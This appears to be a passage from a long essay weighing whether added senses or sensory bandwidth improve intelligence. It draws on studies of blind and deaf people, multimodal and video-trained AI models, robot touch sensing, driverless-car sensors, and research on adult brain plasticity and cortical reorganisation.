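D = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / N(N − 1)

where N is the number of words offered and nᵢ is how often word i came up. D is the chance that two words drawn at random are the same. It was 0.47 for colour, 0.17 for texture and 0.11 for shape. Colour was by far the easiest to describe, and it was also where blind and sighted people disagreed most. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can work out that it has wings and feathers, but nothing about being an elephant implies being grey.

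The inferences miss some detail. When sorting animals by texture, only the sighted group put hippos, rhinos, elephants and pigs in a separate pile. When ordering animals by size, blind participants matched a reference ranking on about 50% of comparisons and sighted participants on 81%. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* likewise reports that blind and sighted people share most of their knowledge of objects but differ in the details, most of all for animals.

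Blind people understand more about colour than the animal cards suggest. They know that two bananas are likely to be the same colour and can explain why, according to the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021). Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. A typical blind person's answers correlated at 0.59 with the sighted average, compared with 0.72 for a typical sighted person. Blind people reasoned from an object's purpose, saying for example that colours grab a child's attention.

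The team put the same questions to a version of GPT-4 that took in only text. Its answers correlated at 0.50 with those of both groups, so a system with no senses had picked up a good part of what people know about how things look, though from far more text than any person reads. It did worse at predicting how much more colourful sighted people would judge one member of a pair than the other. Its correlation with sighted people on this was 0.23, too weak to distinguish from chance, whereas with blind people it was 0.60.

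### Deafblindness and early language

Evidence on deafblindness is much thinner than Byrnes's remark implies. Few deafblind people lack both senses completely, and *Bodily-sensory modalities are linguistic modalities* describes additional disabilities as the norm among those deafblind from birth. In *Cognitive potential of children and adolescents with CHARGE syndrome and deafblindness*, Skei, Skei and colleagues (2024) tested 15 young Norwegians with CHARGE, a rare genetic condition that often impairs both sight and hearing. About half were deafblind. All 15 took a standard intelligence test, then continued from the point where they had failed, with larger print, signed and tactile support, and no time limits. The average score rose from 78.5 to 87.5, and the deafblind children, who had scored lower at first, caught up with the others.

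This shows that an ordinary test can underestimate deafblind children, but it doesn't show that they match children in general, because everyone in the comparison had CHARGE syndrome and the test's norms assume time limits.

Helen Keller, the best-known deafblind person, lost both senses at 19 months and later earned a degree from Radcliffe College. In response to sceptics who have long suspected that her teacher, Anne Sullivan, did the thinking, Godwin's *Once More, with Feeling* notes that independent proctors presented Keller's Radcliffe examinations, that she typed her own replies, and that she kept working for more than thirty years after Sullivan died. People spelled much of what she learned into her hand, letter by letter. At 60 words a minute, half the speed of Zheng and Meister's typist, finger-spelling delivers about 5 bits per second. One exceptional person can't establish what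 is typical, and Keller had sight and hearing for her first 19 months, but a person can evidently be educated through a very slow channel.

A deaf child loses the input from the auditory nerves, which make up a few percent of the fibres that carry sight and sound. How the child develops depends largely on whether the family signs. According to *Somatosensory processing in deaf and deafblind individuals*, about 5% of deaf children are born to deaf parents who sign, and these children learn a full language from birth at the usual pace. Many others have hearing parents who don't sign, and may have no language they can properly perceive until they go to school. If the amount of sensory data mattered most, both groups should develop alike, because they lack the same sense.

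*Deaf children's non-verbal working memory is impacted by their language experience* compares hearing children, deaf children who signed from birth and deaf children who learned to sign later. The tests involved no words. In one, the child had to repeat a sequence of locations backwards. Deaf children as a whole did worse than hearing children, but the late signers accounted for the gap. Those who had signed from birth did about as well as hearing children, though there were only eight of them, so the result needs support from other studies.

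Henner, Caldwell-Harris and colleagues (2016), in *American Sign Language Syntax and Analogical Reasoning Skills*, tested more than 600 pupils aged 7 to 18 at American schools for the deaf. One test asked them to judge the grammar of signed sentences, and the other asked them to complete analogies in sign language. Pupils who had signed from birth did better at every age. Scores were also lower the later a pupil had entered the school, and were generally lowest for those who arrived after the age of 12. Late entry may not explain all of that decline, since many pupils transfer because they are already failing elsewhere. Because the analogies were in sign language, pupils who signed poorly would have struggled with them however well they reasoned.

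The pattern extends to tasks such as switching between rules. *Sensory experience modulates the reorganization of auditory regions for executive processing* reports that a mixed group of deaf adults reacted more slowly than hearing adults on all its tasks, whereas earlier studies found that people who had signed from birth were at least as fast as hearing people. A review, *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*, describes a study that doesn't fit the pattern. Deaf young adults in that study did worse than hearing ones at working out complicated beliefs, and the few who had signed from birth did no better than the rest. The reviewers suspect that the test relied too much on written language.

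Gwern argues against the importance of sensory bandwidth by claiming that deaf and blind people are much worse at language tasks, while their ability to solve unfamiliar problems is often normal. Among deaf people, the language difficulties mainly affect those who learned their first language late. Zheng and Meister estimate that listening to speech brings in about 13 bits per second, roughly a millionth of what the optic nerves carry. Going without this language input in early childhood seems to harm reasoning more than going without sight.

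### Adding pictures to a model's training

Developers can control what a model is trained on, so they can test whether images help. A fair test holds computing constant, because with a fixed budget and network size, every image token displaces a text token. Suppose half the tokens come from images and teach the model nothing about language. The model then has half as much text to learn from, so the data term in the scaling law rises by about 21%. It will match a text-only model on language only if the images help enough to cancel that rise.

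Small models trained on child-sized data were an early test. The best known is by Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University, who in 2024 used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on his head, at intervals, between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They paired video frames with some 37,500 transcribed utterances that the child had heard. One network turned each frame v into a list of numbers, another did the same for each utterance u, and training minimised

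L = −log [ exp(s(v,u)/τ) / Σ exp(s(v,u′)/τ) ]

where s measures how similar two lists are, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over the right utterance and many wrong ones. The loss is small when a frame resembles the words that went with it more than it resembles other words. The researchers then gave the model a word such as "ball" and four pictures. It picked the right picture 62% of the time, and guessing would have given 25%.

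The model showed that a child's own experience contains enough information to link some words to things. It didn't show that seeing improves language, because a model trained without images can't be tested on pictures for comparison. The 2024 BabyLM challenge came closer to testing this. Teams could train models on 100 million words, and in one track half of those words came with images. No entry in that track beat the organisers' baseline models.

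Larger experiments followed. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025), Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models of different sizes on mixtures of images and text. Error fell as computing increased, much as it does in models trained on text alone. In *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), Tong, Fan and colleagues trained models from scratch on text, video and captioned images. Visual data and text complemented each other on later tasks, especially answering questions about pictures. Video did little harm to text prediction but brought no large gain in language ability. They also found that vision needs far more data than language for the same progress.

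These results fit Gwern's 2025 summary that training on several kinds of input is useful but has not much changed how fast models improve with scale. Gwern adds that training on robot data had produced no benefit for other tasks, while robots had gained a lot from models trained on text, which is the opposite of what the sensing argument implies. Hardly anyone has run the decisive experiment, which would train two models of leading size on the same computing budget, one with video and one without, and compare them on reasoning. It would be very expensive, and developers who want their product to handle images have no reason to build the model without video.

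Models trained mostly on video have improved at tasks involving the visible world. After training V-JEPA 2 on a million hours of video, Meta's researchers trained it further on less than 62 hours of footage from robot arms, so that it could predict the effect of a movement. It then controlled arms in laboratories absent from its training data, by predicting the results of many possible movements and choosing the one whose result best matched a picture of the goal. It picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in the right place in 65 to 80% of attempts. In 2026 its successor, V-JEPA 2.1, raised the success rate for grasping by 20 percentage points. Nobody has reported that either model reasons better about anything that isn't visible.

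Even models trained on enormous amounts of video are unreliable at judging what is physically possible. IntPhys 2, a test Meta released in 2025, presents pairs of clips, one of which shows something impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. People get nearly all of them right, but most of the models Meta tested did little better than chance.

### Proofs without eyes

Mathematics is the clearest case of ability without much sensing. In December 2026 Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions about the statistics of number-theoretic objects called class groups. A team of AI agents did the work under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026). A month earlier OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of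 matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Either problem can be stated in a few thousand characters, which is a few thousand bits, and sensors would not have helped the machines while they were working.

Extra senses may have contributed earlier, during training. DeepMind's agents ran on an internal version of Gemini 4, and Gemini models take in images, sound and video. Byrnes makes the related point that anyone comparing how much data a sighted person and a leading model have received should count the pictures the model trained on. Perhaps diagrams and photographs improved Gemini's spatial reasoning in a way that helped it with algebra, but the proofs can't show whether they did.

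DeepSeekMath-V2 makes it less likely that a model needs extra senses to be highly capable. The model, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, takes in only text. It solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Sighted people wrote the text it learned from, so it benefited indirectly from human senses, as Helen Keller did, but it needed no senses of its own to reach that level.

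This would not surprise LeCun, who already accepts that language models handle symbols well. His evidence that video matters, according to The Next Web, is that there are still no domestic robots and no machine can do what a house cat does. Machines can be good with symbols and still lack these physical abilities, which suggests that the value of a sense depends on the task, and that no general measure of capability rises with every added sensor.

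### Twelve kinds of colour receptor

Mantis shrimp, a group of marine crustaceans, have up to 12 types of colour receptor, while people have three. In 2014 Hanne Thoen and colleagues tested how well the animals could tell colours apart with these extra receptors. They used food rewards to train them to approach whichever of two optical fibres glowed in a particular colour, then made the two colours more and more alike. The animals began to fail when the wavelengths were between 25 and 12 nanometres apart, whereas people can distinguish colours that differ by only a few nanometres.

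People do better with fewer receptor types because their nerve cells compare the receptors' outputs. Human cone types respond to broad, overlapping ranges of wavelength, so a small change in wavelength raises one output and lowers another. The ratio between them shifts noticeably even when neither changes much. The shrimp's 12 types have narrow ranges spread over about 420 nanometres, or one every 35 nanometres. Thoen's team proposed that the animal makes few comparisons and instead registers which receptors respond as its eyes sweep across an object. This method would be coarse but quick, and would need very little processing in the brain.

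This explanation is uncertain. In 2022 researchers from the same laboratory found that mantis shrimp easily told pale colours from grey, and that their performance declined the longer they lived under artificial light. Living in a tank may therefore have caused some of the poor scores. The animals also see ultraviolet light and several forms of polarised light that people can't, so the extra receptors widen the range of what they can detect, but don't help them make finer distinctions. To make those, a machine with twelve kinds of sensor would likewise need a way to compare their readings.

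### Two ways to equip a car

Makers of driverless cars disagree about how many sensors a car needs, and their choices look like a natural experiment. Tesla began dropping radar in 2021 and relies on cameras alone, reasoning that people drive with their eyes. Waymo combines cameras, lidar and radar, but it has also reduced its sensor count, from 40 to 23, not counting microphones. Its fifth-generation system had 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars, while its sixth has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. Waymo kept all three kinds of sensor and cut mostly cameras, where the views overlapped most.

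Waymo reported that over 127 million miles without a human driver, up to September 2025, its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads. The older, more heavily equipped cars drove almost all of those miles. The comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from lidar, because the system also never drinks, texts or speeds.

Comparing Waymo with Tesla is no better as a test of extra sensors. For most of the 10 billion miles driven on Tesla's software, a person at the wheel could step in. Many of the miles were on motorways, and the two companies' software differs as much as their sensors. Comparing Waymo's own two generations would be fairer, although the newer one also has better cameras, new chips and a different vehicle.

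Even a perfect comparison would take a long time. Suppose one fleet has r injury crashes per million miles, a second has 20% fewer, and each drives m million miles. The expected difference is 0.2rm crashes, and chance alone makes the difference vary by about √(1.8rm). For the difference to be twice as large as that variation,

0.2rm = 2√(1.8rm), so rm = 180

The first fleet must have 180 injury crashes. At one such crash per million miles, both fleets would have to drive 180 million miles in similar conditions, and by then their makers would have changed the software many times. Until the newer cars have a comparable record, the safety data can't rule out that a car needs 40 sensors to drive better than a person. The data can't yet show whether cameras alone are enough.

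### Where touch helps

Robots that handle objects gain more plainly from an added sense. When a gripper closes on something, its own fingers hide the point of contact from the camera, and the quantities that matter most there are invisible anyway. To lift an object of mass m with two fingers, each finger must press with a force of at least

N = mg / 2μ

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ describes how well the fingers grip the surface. For a full one-litre carton of milk and μ = 0.5, that is about 10 newtons. An empty carton of 50 grams needs only half a newton, and 10 might crush it. The two cartons look the same from outside.

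In 2017, Roberto Calandra and colleagues tested whether touch helps a robot grasp objects, using more than 9,000 grasps. Each finger of their gripper had a soft gel pad with a small camera behind it, which filmed how the gel deformed on contact. They trained networks on vision, touch or both to predict whether a grasp would hold. Adding touch to vision made the robot substantially better at grasping. People also depend on touch. In a demonstration from a Swedish laboratory, a woman who normally lit a match in a few seconds took about four times as long after an anaesthetic had numbed her fingertips, though she could still see her hands.

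Decision theory gives a way to say what such a sensor is worth. If a robot chooses an action a to get the highest expected score U, and a sensor reading y arrives before it chooses, the value of the sensor is

V = E[maxₐ E(U | a, y)] − maxₐ E(U | a)

The first term is the average score when the robot can adapt to the reading, and the second is the best average score it can get without one. V is never negative for a robot that reasons perfectly and uses no resources to read the sensor, but it is zero unless some reading would change what the robot does. Suppose half the cartons are full and half are empty, and a successful lift scores 1. A robot without touch must use one grip, firm or gentle, for every carton, so it succeeds half the time. With a sensor that detects when a carton starts to slip, the robot can identify which kind it is holding and succeed every time, so V = 0.5. The sensor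 provides only one bit per carton. A second camera would provide hundreds of millions of bits per second, but its value for this task would be zero because full and empty cartons look alike.

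## How far a brain can rewire itself

The argument from hardware begins with the premise that brains cannot rewire themselves quickly, though Bostrom allows that fine details can change within days. Neuroscientists call any lasting change in a brain's connections, or in their strengths, "plasticity" if experience or injury causes it. These changes can take anywhere from a minute to most of a year, so the premise may be true of some kinds and false of others.

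### Four kinds of change

The quickest lasting change is in the strength of existing synapses. In 1998 Guo-qiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo made pairs of connected rat neurons in a dish fire one just after the other, once a second for a minute. When the sending cell fired first, the synapse was stronger 20 to 30 minutes later. When the receiving cell fired first, it was weaker. The size of the change roughly follows

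Δw = A e^(−Δt/τ)

where Δw is the change in strength, Δt is the gap between the two spikes, τ is about 20 milliseconds, and A is positive or negative depending on which cell fired first. A gap of 10 milliseconds has about 12 times the effect of a gap of 60. In living animals, a few strong bursts of stimulation can strengthen a synapse for hours and sometimes for weeks.

Synapses also appear and disappear. Most of the synapses that excite cells in the cortex sit on spines, tiny bumps on the receiving cell, and a microscope can follow individual spines in a living mouse. Two teams did this in 2002 and got different results. Joshua Trachtenberg and colleagues found that about half the spines in the whisker area lasted at least a month, while the rest lasted a few days or less. Jaime Grutzendler and colleagues found that 96% of spines in the visual area of adult mice were still there after a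 month. The surgery may explain part of the disagreement, because one team removed a piece of skull and the other only thinned it. Even at the lower rate, a human brain that replaced 4% of its hundred trillion synapses every month would replace about 1.5 million a second. Learning speeds up the process. In 2009 Tonghui Xu and colleagues saw new spines in the motor cortex within an hour of a mouse's first training at reaching for seeds, so Bostrom's "days" is too slow for changes this fine.

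The long-range fibres that link distant parts of the brain mostly grow before birth or soon after. Their insulation can still change in adults, which alters how fast they carry signals. Jan Scholz and colleagues may have detected this change in 2009, when they scanned people before and after six weeks of juggling practice. New long-range fibres are much rarer. A cut nerve in the arm regrows at about a millimetre a day, but cut fibres in an adult brain or spinal cord hardly regrow at all. Even at the arm's rate, a fibre would need more than three months to cross ten centimetres of brain.

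The largest change would be for a whole brain area to take on a function unrelated to its original one. Neuroscientists call this cortical reorganisation and disagree about whether it happens.

| What changes | Time it takes in an adult |
|---|---|
| Strength of a synapse | minutes |
| Growth and loss of synapses | an hour to months |
| Insulation of long-range fibres | weeks |
| New fibres between neighbouring nuclei, after injury | about six months or more |
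| Function of a whole area | disputed |

### How much the genes can specify

"Fixed from birth" might suggest that genes lay down the whole wiring diagram, but the genome, which Patel considers too small to hold the results of training, is also too small for that. Zheng and Meister compare two upper bounds in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. A brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, and if each can take one of 32 distinguishable strengths, its strength is worth 5 bits:

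10¹⁴ synapses × 5 bits = 5 × 10¹⁴ bits

Recording the strength of every synapse in the brain would take roughly 50 terabytes. The genome's 3 billion letters hold only 6 × 10⁹ bits, or about 0.8 gigabytes. Even if every letter helped to wire the brain, there would be only one for every 33,000 synapses. Both figures are generous, since much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain and most combinations of synapses would not make a working one. But the 50 terabytes also leave out which cells each synapse joins. Picking one target from 10¹¹ neurons takes up to log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, seven times as many as recording the strength, though most connections are local and need fewer.

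Genes overcome the shortage by setting general rules. The human retina contains many millions of neurons but only about 100 types, and the cells of each type are spread evenly across it. Connections depend on type, so a change to one gene can alter the same connection in thousands of places. A hundred types form 10,000 ordered pairs, so at ten bits per pair, rules for every possible connection between types would take 100,000 bits, or 1/60,000 of the genome.

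Genes cannot specify every synapse, but they do seem to specify roughly where each kind of work takes place. Experience need not supply the remaining detail, because chance can settle whatever the genetic rules leave open, and the rules can still produce a reliable layout. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) cites evidence that the brain's map of the body is largely in place at birth, though a fetus has had little to touch. It also cites a study of fish that developed working visual circuits without any neural activity to guide them.

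### Ferrets that saw with auditory cortex

The most famous attempt to change that layout used newborn ferrets. Signals from the ears normally pass through a relay in the thalamus, deep in the brain, to the primary auditory cortex, the first cortical area for hearing. Mriganka Sur and colleagues operated on ferrets a day after birth so that fibres from the retina grew into this relay, but they did not operate on the cortex itself.

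When the ferrets were grown, cells in their auditory cortex responded to light. Patches of cells responded most strongly to edges at particular angles, and together these patches formed an orientation map of the kind normally found in visual cortex. The sideways connections within the area had also come to resemble those of visual cortex.

A later experiment tested whether the ferrets could use these signals. The researchers rewired one side of the brain and trained the animals to respond differently to lights and sounds. The ferrets responded correctly to lights on the side that the rewired pathway served, so they were treating the signals as sight. Destroying the normal visual relay made no significant difference. When the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the animals could no longer detect those lights, though they still detected sounds.

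Makin and Krakauer count a change as reorganisation only if it meets three criteria:

1. The area receives a new input or, in motor cortex, drives a new output.
2. It performs a computation that it does not perform in an ordinary animal.
3. The rest of the brain uses that computation to guide behaviour.

The surgeons supplied the new input to the ferrets' auditory cortex, and the orientation map there looks like a new computation. The test doesn't show that the animals used this map, because they only had to notice a light, and auditory cortex already detects signals. Sur's team had itself suggested that the primary sensory areas all perform similar operations on whatever input reaches them. Makin and Krakauer add that nobody knows whether the rewiring would work in an area with a different structure, such as the prefrontal cortex.

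Testing whether a ferret can tell vertical stripes from horizontal ones with its rewired cortex could settle whether the circuit changed how it works. For now, it remains possible that the circuit kept working as it always had, even though the animal gained sight from tissue that normally serves hearing. The rewiring required surgery in the first day of life.

### The case against takeovers

Makin and Krakauer argue that most reports of reorganisation describe a more modest change, in which existing inputs gain influence. Cells often receive weak inputs that stronger ones mask or that neighbouring cells suppress. When the dominant input disappears, the weak ones become detectable at once, and practice can then strengthen them. An area may therefore appear to have changed its function without receiving any new connections.

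One of their examples comes from mice. Each large whisker has its own cluster of cells in the cortex, called a barrel. Researchers used a small stroke to destroy the barrel of one whisker, C1, and then watched the cells in the barrels around it. Some of these had always responded to C1 as well as to their own whisker. If neighbouring tissue takes over lost functions, more cells should have started responding to C1. Instead, fewer cells responded to C1 after the stroke, and they responded more weakly. The number of responding cells recovered by itself, but their responses stayed weak until the researchers plucked all the other whiskers, which forced the mouse to rely on C1. The responses then grew stronger, but only in the kind of cell that had been tuned to C1 before the stroke, and the researchers found no other cells that had started responding to it.

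Recordings from monkeys in the 1980s had seemed to show the opposite. After a monkey lost a finger, the part of the cortex that had served it began responding to the neighbouring fingers. When researchers cut the nerve that serves most of the palm, that nerve's part of the cortex began responding to the back of the hand. But most of that change appeared as soon as they cut the nerve, too soon for new fibres to have grown. The new responses became more precise over the following weeks and months, and changes in synaptic strength could explain that.

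Some apparent takeovers of cortex may result from how researchers draw the map. They usually assign each spot to the body part that excites it most. For example, a spot that responds with a strength of 10 to the index finger, 4 to the thumb and 3 to the middle finger would be assigned to the index finger. If that finger were lost, the spot would be reassigned to the thumb, even though its cells hadn't changed. One team numbed a finger in human volunteers, and the neighbouring fingers seemed to invade its territory. When the team redrew the map from scans taken before the anaesthetic, ignoring responses to the same finger, the apparent invasion was statistically identical.

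Braille reading is the best-known human case. Skilled blind readers manage about 7.5 characters a second from dots 2.3 millimetres apart, and their visual cortex is active while they read. In the 1990s, researchers disrupted this activity with magnetic pulses, and the readers made twice as many errors as with sham pulses, which suggested that the visual cortex was helping to process touch. Makin and Krakauer are suspicious of this interpretation because the pulses disrupted reading more there than over the touch area for the reading hand, which should matter at least as much to reading by touch. In a later study, pulses over the visual cortex also disrupted blind people's processing of word meanings, so the Braille errors may have had nothing to do with feeling the dots. The effects of such pulses also spread beyond the targeted area.

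In blind people, the parts of visual cortex that respond most to touch and sound are the higher areas, which receive some input from other senses in everyone. Sighted people who learn to read Braille by touch activate a region that normally processes the appearance of written words. A region that responds to pictures of bodies also responds, in blind people, to hand shapes they feel. Blind Braille readers have a sharper sense of touch, but in one study sighted people reached the same level after a few days of practice. Detailed scans of three people born without eyes showed that their fingers took up no more of the touch cortex than other people's.

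Experiments on deaf cats give stronger evidence, because researchers can switch a patch of cortex off by cooling it and back on by letting it warm. Cats born deaf are better than hearing cats at locating things at the edge of their vision and at detecting motion. Cooling an auditory area that normally locates sounds removed their advantage in locating things by sight. Cooling another auditory area, also involved in spatial hearing, removed their advantage in detecting motion. Cooling the primary auditory cortex had no effect on vision. In a related experiment, cooling a visual area abolished performance in both deaf and hearing cats.

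So an area that located sounds now helped to locate things by sight, which most people would call a new function. Makin and Krakauer's claim still makes predictions, so it is more than a choice about how to define "function". It implies that an area can help another sense only where its usual computation fits the task, and that animals with all their senses should already have some input from that other sense in the area. Both hold for the cats, since the task in each case is locating things, and some cells in the same areas respond to visual stimuli in cats that can hear.

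### Before and after an amputation

Studies of amputees were long limited because nobody had scanned the same people before they lost the limb. In *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025) scanned three adults before and after they had an arm amputated for medical reasons. Recruitment took seven years. Of 18 candidates, the team tested six before surgery and completed the study with three. Each was scanned twice before the operation, then again three months and six months after it. One returned after 18 months and another after five years.

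In the scanner, the participants moved one finger at a time, pursed their lips and curled their toes. After surgery, they tried to move the fingers of the missing hand, which all three could still feel. The study distinguishes this from imagining the movements, which is how the University of Cambridge describes the task. When the participants tried to move the missing fingers, muscles in the remaining part of the arm contracted and the hand area became active. The hand area did not become active when they only imagined the movement.

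The maps barely changed. For each finger, the patterns of activity before the operation and six months afterwards had a correlation between 0.68 and 0.91, within the range for 16 people with both arms scanned over the same period. The team also trained a program to identify fingers from the scans taken before surgery and tested it on the later ones. It was right 90% of the time after 18 months for one participant, 89% after six months for another, and 67% after five years for the third, whose control of the fingers had been poor before the operation. Judging by the statistics, the program probably had to tell fingers apart in pairs, so guessing would have scored 50%.

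Lip activity did not spread into the hand area in any of the three, or in 26 people who had lost an arm an average of 23.5 years earlier. In two participants, the patterns for different fingers were slightly less distinct at the last scan than at the start. Schone and colleagues think the long gap between scans could explain this.

### Objections to the stable map

Three people are enough to refute the claim that losing an arm always triggers a takeover, but too few to show how common takeovers are. The method also misses small changes. The scanner measured activity in cubes two millimetres wide, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons, and many of those neurons could change their connections without altering the cube's total activity.

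In *Adult human cortex does not reorganize after amputation* (Askham, 2025), Ben Godde, a neuroscientist at Constructor University, raised other doubts. The old monkey experiments mapped the cortex by touching the skin, whereas these participants moved or tried to move, which sends signals to the touch area from within the brain, so a map drawn from touch might still have shifted. The participants' arms were also already damaged, so some change could have happened before the first scan. Makin replied that moving the lips also stimulates the skin, and the lip map did not shift. Her reply does not cover the hand, because nobody can touch a missing hand and its map after surgery reflects only attempted movement. According to Askham, Godde also thinks that the unmasking of old connections is a form of functional reorganisation, so part of the disagreement is about what "reorganisation" means.

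Juan de los Reyes Aguilar, who works at a Spanish spinal injury hospital, says in Science Media Centre Spain's *The “body map” integrated into the brain does not change* (2025) that a spinal cord injury is more likely than an amputation to cause the cortex to reorganise. An amputation leaves the sensory nerve cells alive and still sending signals to the cortex, while a spinal cord injury cuts those signals off completely. He also notes that the surgeons stitched the severed nerves into other muscles, though according to the study they did this for only one of the three participants.

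Findings in monkeys with spinal injuries partly support him. In *Somatotopic Organization of the Ventroposterior Nucleus of the Thalamus in Macaque Monkeys*, Jain, Qi and colleagues (2026) summarise their earlier work in adults, which found that when an injury cuts off touch signals from the hand, cells throughout the hand area start to respond to touch on the chin. An earlier study by members of the same team found that this takes six months or more. The cause lies in the brainstem, far below the cortex, where fibres from the relay station for the face grow into the neighbouring station for the hand. The old pathway then carries face signals up to the hand area.

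Makin and Krakauer accept this explanation and say it supports their view, since the cortex receives its input along the same route as before. They add that the chin responses are weaker than those in the face area. For the question of whether brains can change their wiring, where the new fibres grow matters less than the fact that they grow in adult primates, across a short distance and over several months. It is less certain whether fibres within the cortex also change. *Characterizing Evoked Movement Patterns and Connectivity in Sensorimotor Cortex After Sensory Loss* (2025), a study of squirrel monkeys, cites earlier evidence that they do, but Makin and Krakauer cite a study that found no measurable increase in fibres crossing the border between hand and face.

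Age at injury changes the outcome, though not always in the expected direction. Jain and colleagues cut the same spinal pathway in four newborn monkeys and mapped the thalamus three to five years later. The three monkeys operated on at three or five days old had a nearly normal map of the body, though the cells responded weakly and to larger patches of skin. Signals were probably arriving through another spinal pathway whose fibres had not yet withdrawn to their adult positions at the time of surgery. In the monkey operated on at nine days, most of the affected cells responded to nothing. The delay of a few days seems to have prevented this kind of repair, and the adult kind, which uses signals from the chin, appeared only in traces.

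People born without a hand differ from amputees too. In *Complex pattern of facial remapping in somatosensory cortex*, Root, Muret and colleagues (2022) compared 21 of them with 17 amputees and 22 people with two hands, scanning them all as they moved their forehead, nose, lips and tongue. In the group born without a hand, lip and tongue activity had shifted towards the unused hand area. Forehead activity had shifted away from it, even though the forehead is next to the hand on the human map and should have taken over if unused cortex were simply claimed by its neighbour. Root and colleagues mention that behaviour may shape the change, since people with one hand often use their mouths to hold and open things. The amputees showed little sign of any such shift. Earlier results for amputees were less clear. *Reassessing cortical reorganization in the primary sensorimotor cortex following arm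 amputation* (2015) reported that their lip area had shifted by 7.8 millimetres on average.

Blindness from birth is the most serious challenge to Makin and Krakauer. In people who have never seen, the visual cortex responds to speech and arithmetic. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, report that it responds more strongly to sentences with complicated grammar and to harder sums, and that people with more activity there do better on tests of grammar. Xiao and colleagues call the three criteria reasonable, but they doubt that unmasked inputs could produce responses that track the difficulty of a sentence, since detecting edges and parsing clauses have little in common. Makin and Krakauer reply that such tasks are full of confounds. For example, harder sentences also demand more attention, which affects activity in many areas.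 The critics lack an experiment, like the cooling of the cats' cortex, to show that blind people need their visual cortex to understand grammar.

*Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks* compares the resting brain activity of 475 infants with that of blind and sighted adults. In the infants, activity in the secondary visual areas correlated more strongly with activity in the prefrontal cortex than with activity in the areas for hearing and touch. Blind adults have the same pattern, and sighted adults have the reverse. Blindness may therefore preserve a link that vision usually weakens. This fits Makin and Krakauer's view that the connections are there from the start, but it also means that years of experience help determine which areas work together.

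Animal evidence also suggests that a brain area can take on new inputs if it loses its usual ones very early. *Short-Term Visual Deprivation, Tactile Acuity, and Haptic Solid Shape Discrimination* describes an experiment in which researchers removed the eyes of opossums four days after birth. In adulthood, cells in what would have been the primary visual cortex responded to touch, sound or both. Opossums are born at a much earlier stage of development than people, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens to a human brain after birth.

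### New inputs for adult brains

An adult brain could use a new sensor without any area changing its function, provided the signals reach a circuit that can handle them. Male squirrel monkeys, for example, have only two kinds of cone and can't tell red from green. In 2009 Katherine Mancuso and colleagues used a harmless virus to carry the human gene for a third pigment into the cones of two adult males. About 20 weeks later, both began to pass colour tests that they had always failed, and they kept the ability for more than two years. The improvement came when the cones started to produce the pigment in quantity, so the brain needed little or no extra time to learn. Its circuits already compared the outputs of neighbouring cones, and once some cones responded to different wavelengths, the same comparison could separate red from green.

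A cochlear implant replaces the ear's sensory cells with about 12 to 22 electrodes that stimulate the auditory nerve directly. The signal is crude, since a healthy ear has some 3,500 of the cells that send most sound information to the brain. Yet most adults who went deaf after learning to speak can follow conversation in a quiet room within months of getting an implant. Makin and Krakauer report that implants for children born deaf work best when fitted before the first birthday, though children over seven can still gain a reasonable amount of hearing. People deaf from birth who receive their first implant as adults usually understand much less speech. Their auditory cortex has not switched to processing vision, however. In adult cats born deaf and then given implants, cells in one of the auditory areas that had shown extra visual responses reacted to the new signals much as cells there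 do in hearing cats.

Retinal implants have been less successful. Zheng and Meister write that after decades of work, every patient with an electrode array in the eye remained legally blind and the main companies had closed. They would rather have a computer describe the scene aloud. Their assessment now looks too pessimistic. In October 2025 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a trial of PRIMA, a chip two millimetres wide with 378 light-sensitive pixels, in people who had lost their central vision to macular degeneration. Of the 32 participants tested after a year, 26 could read substantially more of an eye chart. All had been able to see for most of their lives, so the chip restored a familiar input.

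Sensory substitution sends the signals of a missing sense through a working one. In 1969 Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues connected a camera to 400 vibrating points in the back of a chair. Blind people who sat in it learned to recognise objects from the pattern on their skin, and with practice they came to perceive the objects as being in front of them, as long as they controlled the camera themselves. Peter Meijer's system, the vOICe, turns pictures into sound. An early version converted an image of 64 by 64 pixels, in 16 shades of grey, into about a second of tones:

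64 × 64 × 4 bits ≈ 16,000 bits per second

This raw bit rate is about 1/600 of the information rate that Koch and colleagues estimated for one optic nerve. People blind from birth have nevertheless learned, over tens of hours, to identify letters and postures by sound. After this training, the brain region that responds to bodies in sighted people responded to body shapes conveyed by sound.

Engineers can also add senses that no person ever had. In 2005 Saskia Nagel and colleagues gave four volunteers a belt that always vibrated on the side facing north. After six weeks, two of them said that their sense of space had changed. In 2013 Eric Thomson and colleagues wired an infrared detector to electrodes in the whisker area of rats' cortex. The rats took about a month to learn to find infrared lamps. When members of the same laboratory used four detectors facing different directions, the animals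 learned in under four days. Swapping the connections between detectors and electrodes immediately worsened their performance. Cells in the whisker area responded to both infrared signals and whiskers, so the new sense hadn't replaced the old one.

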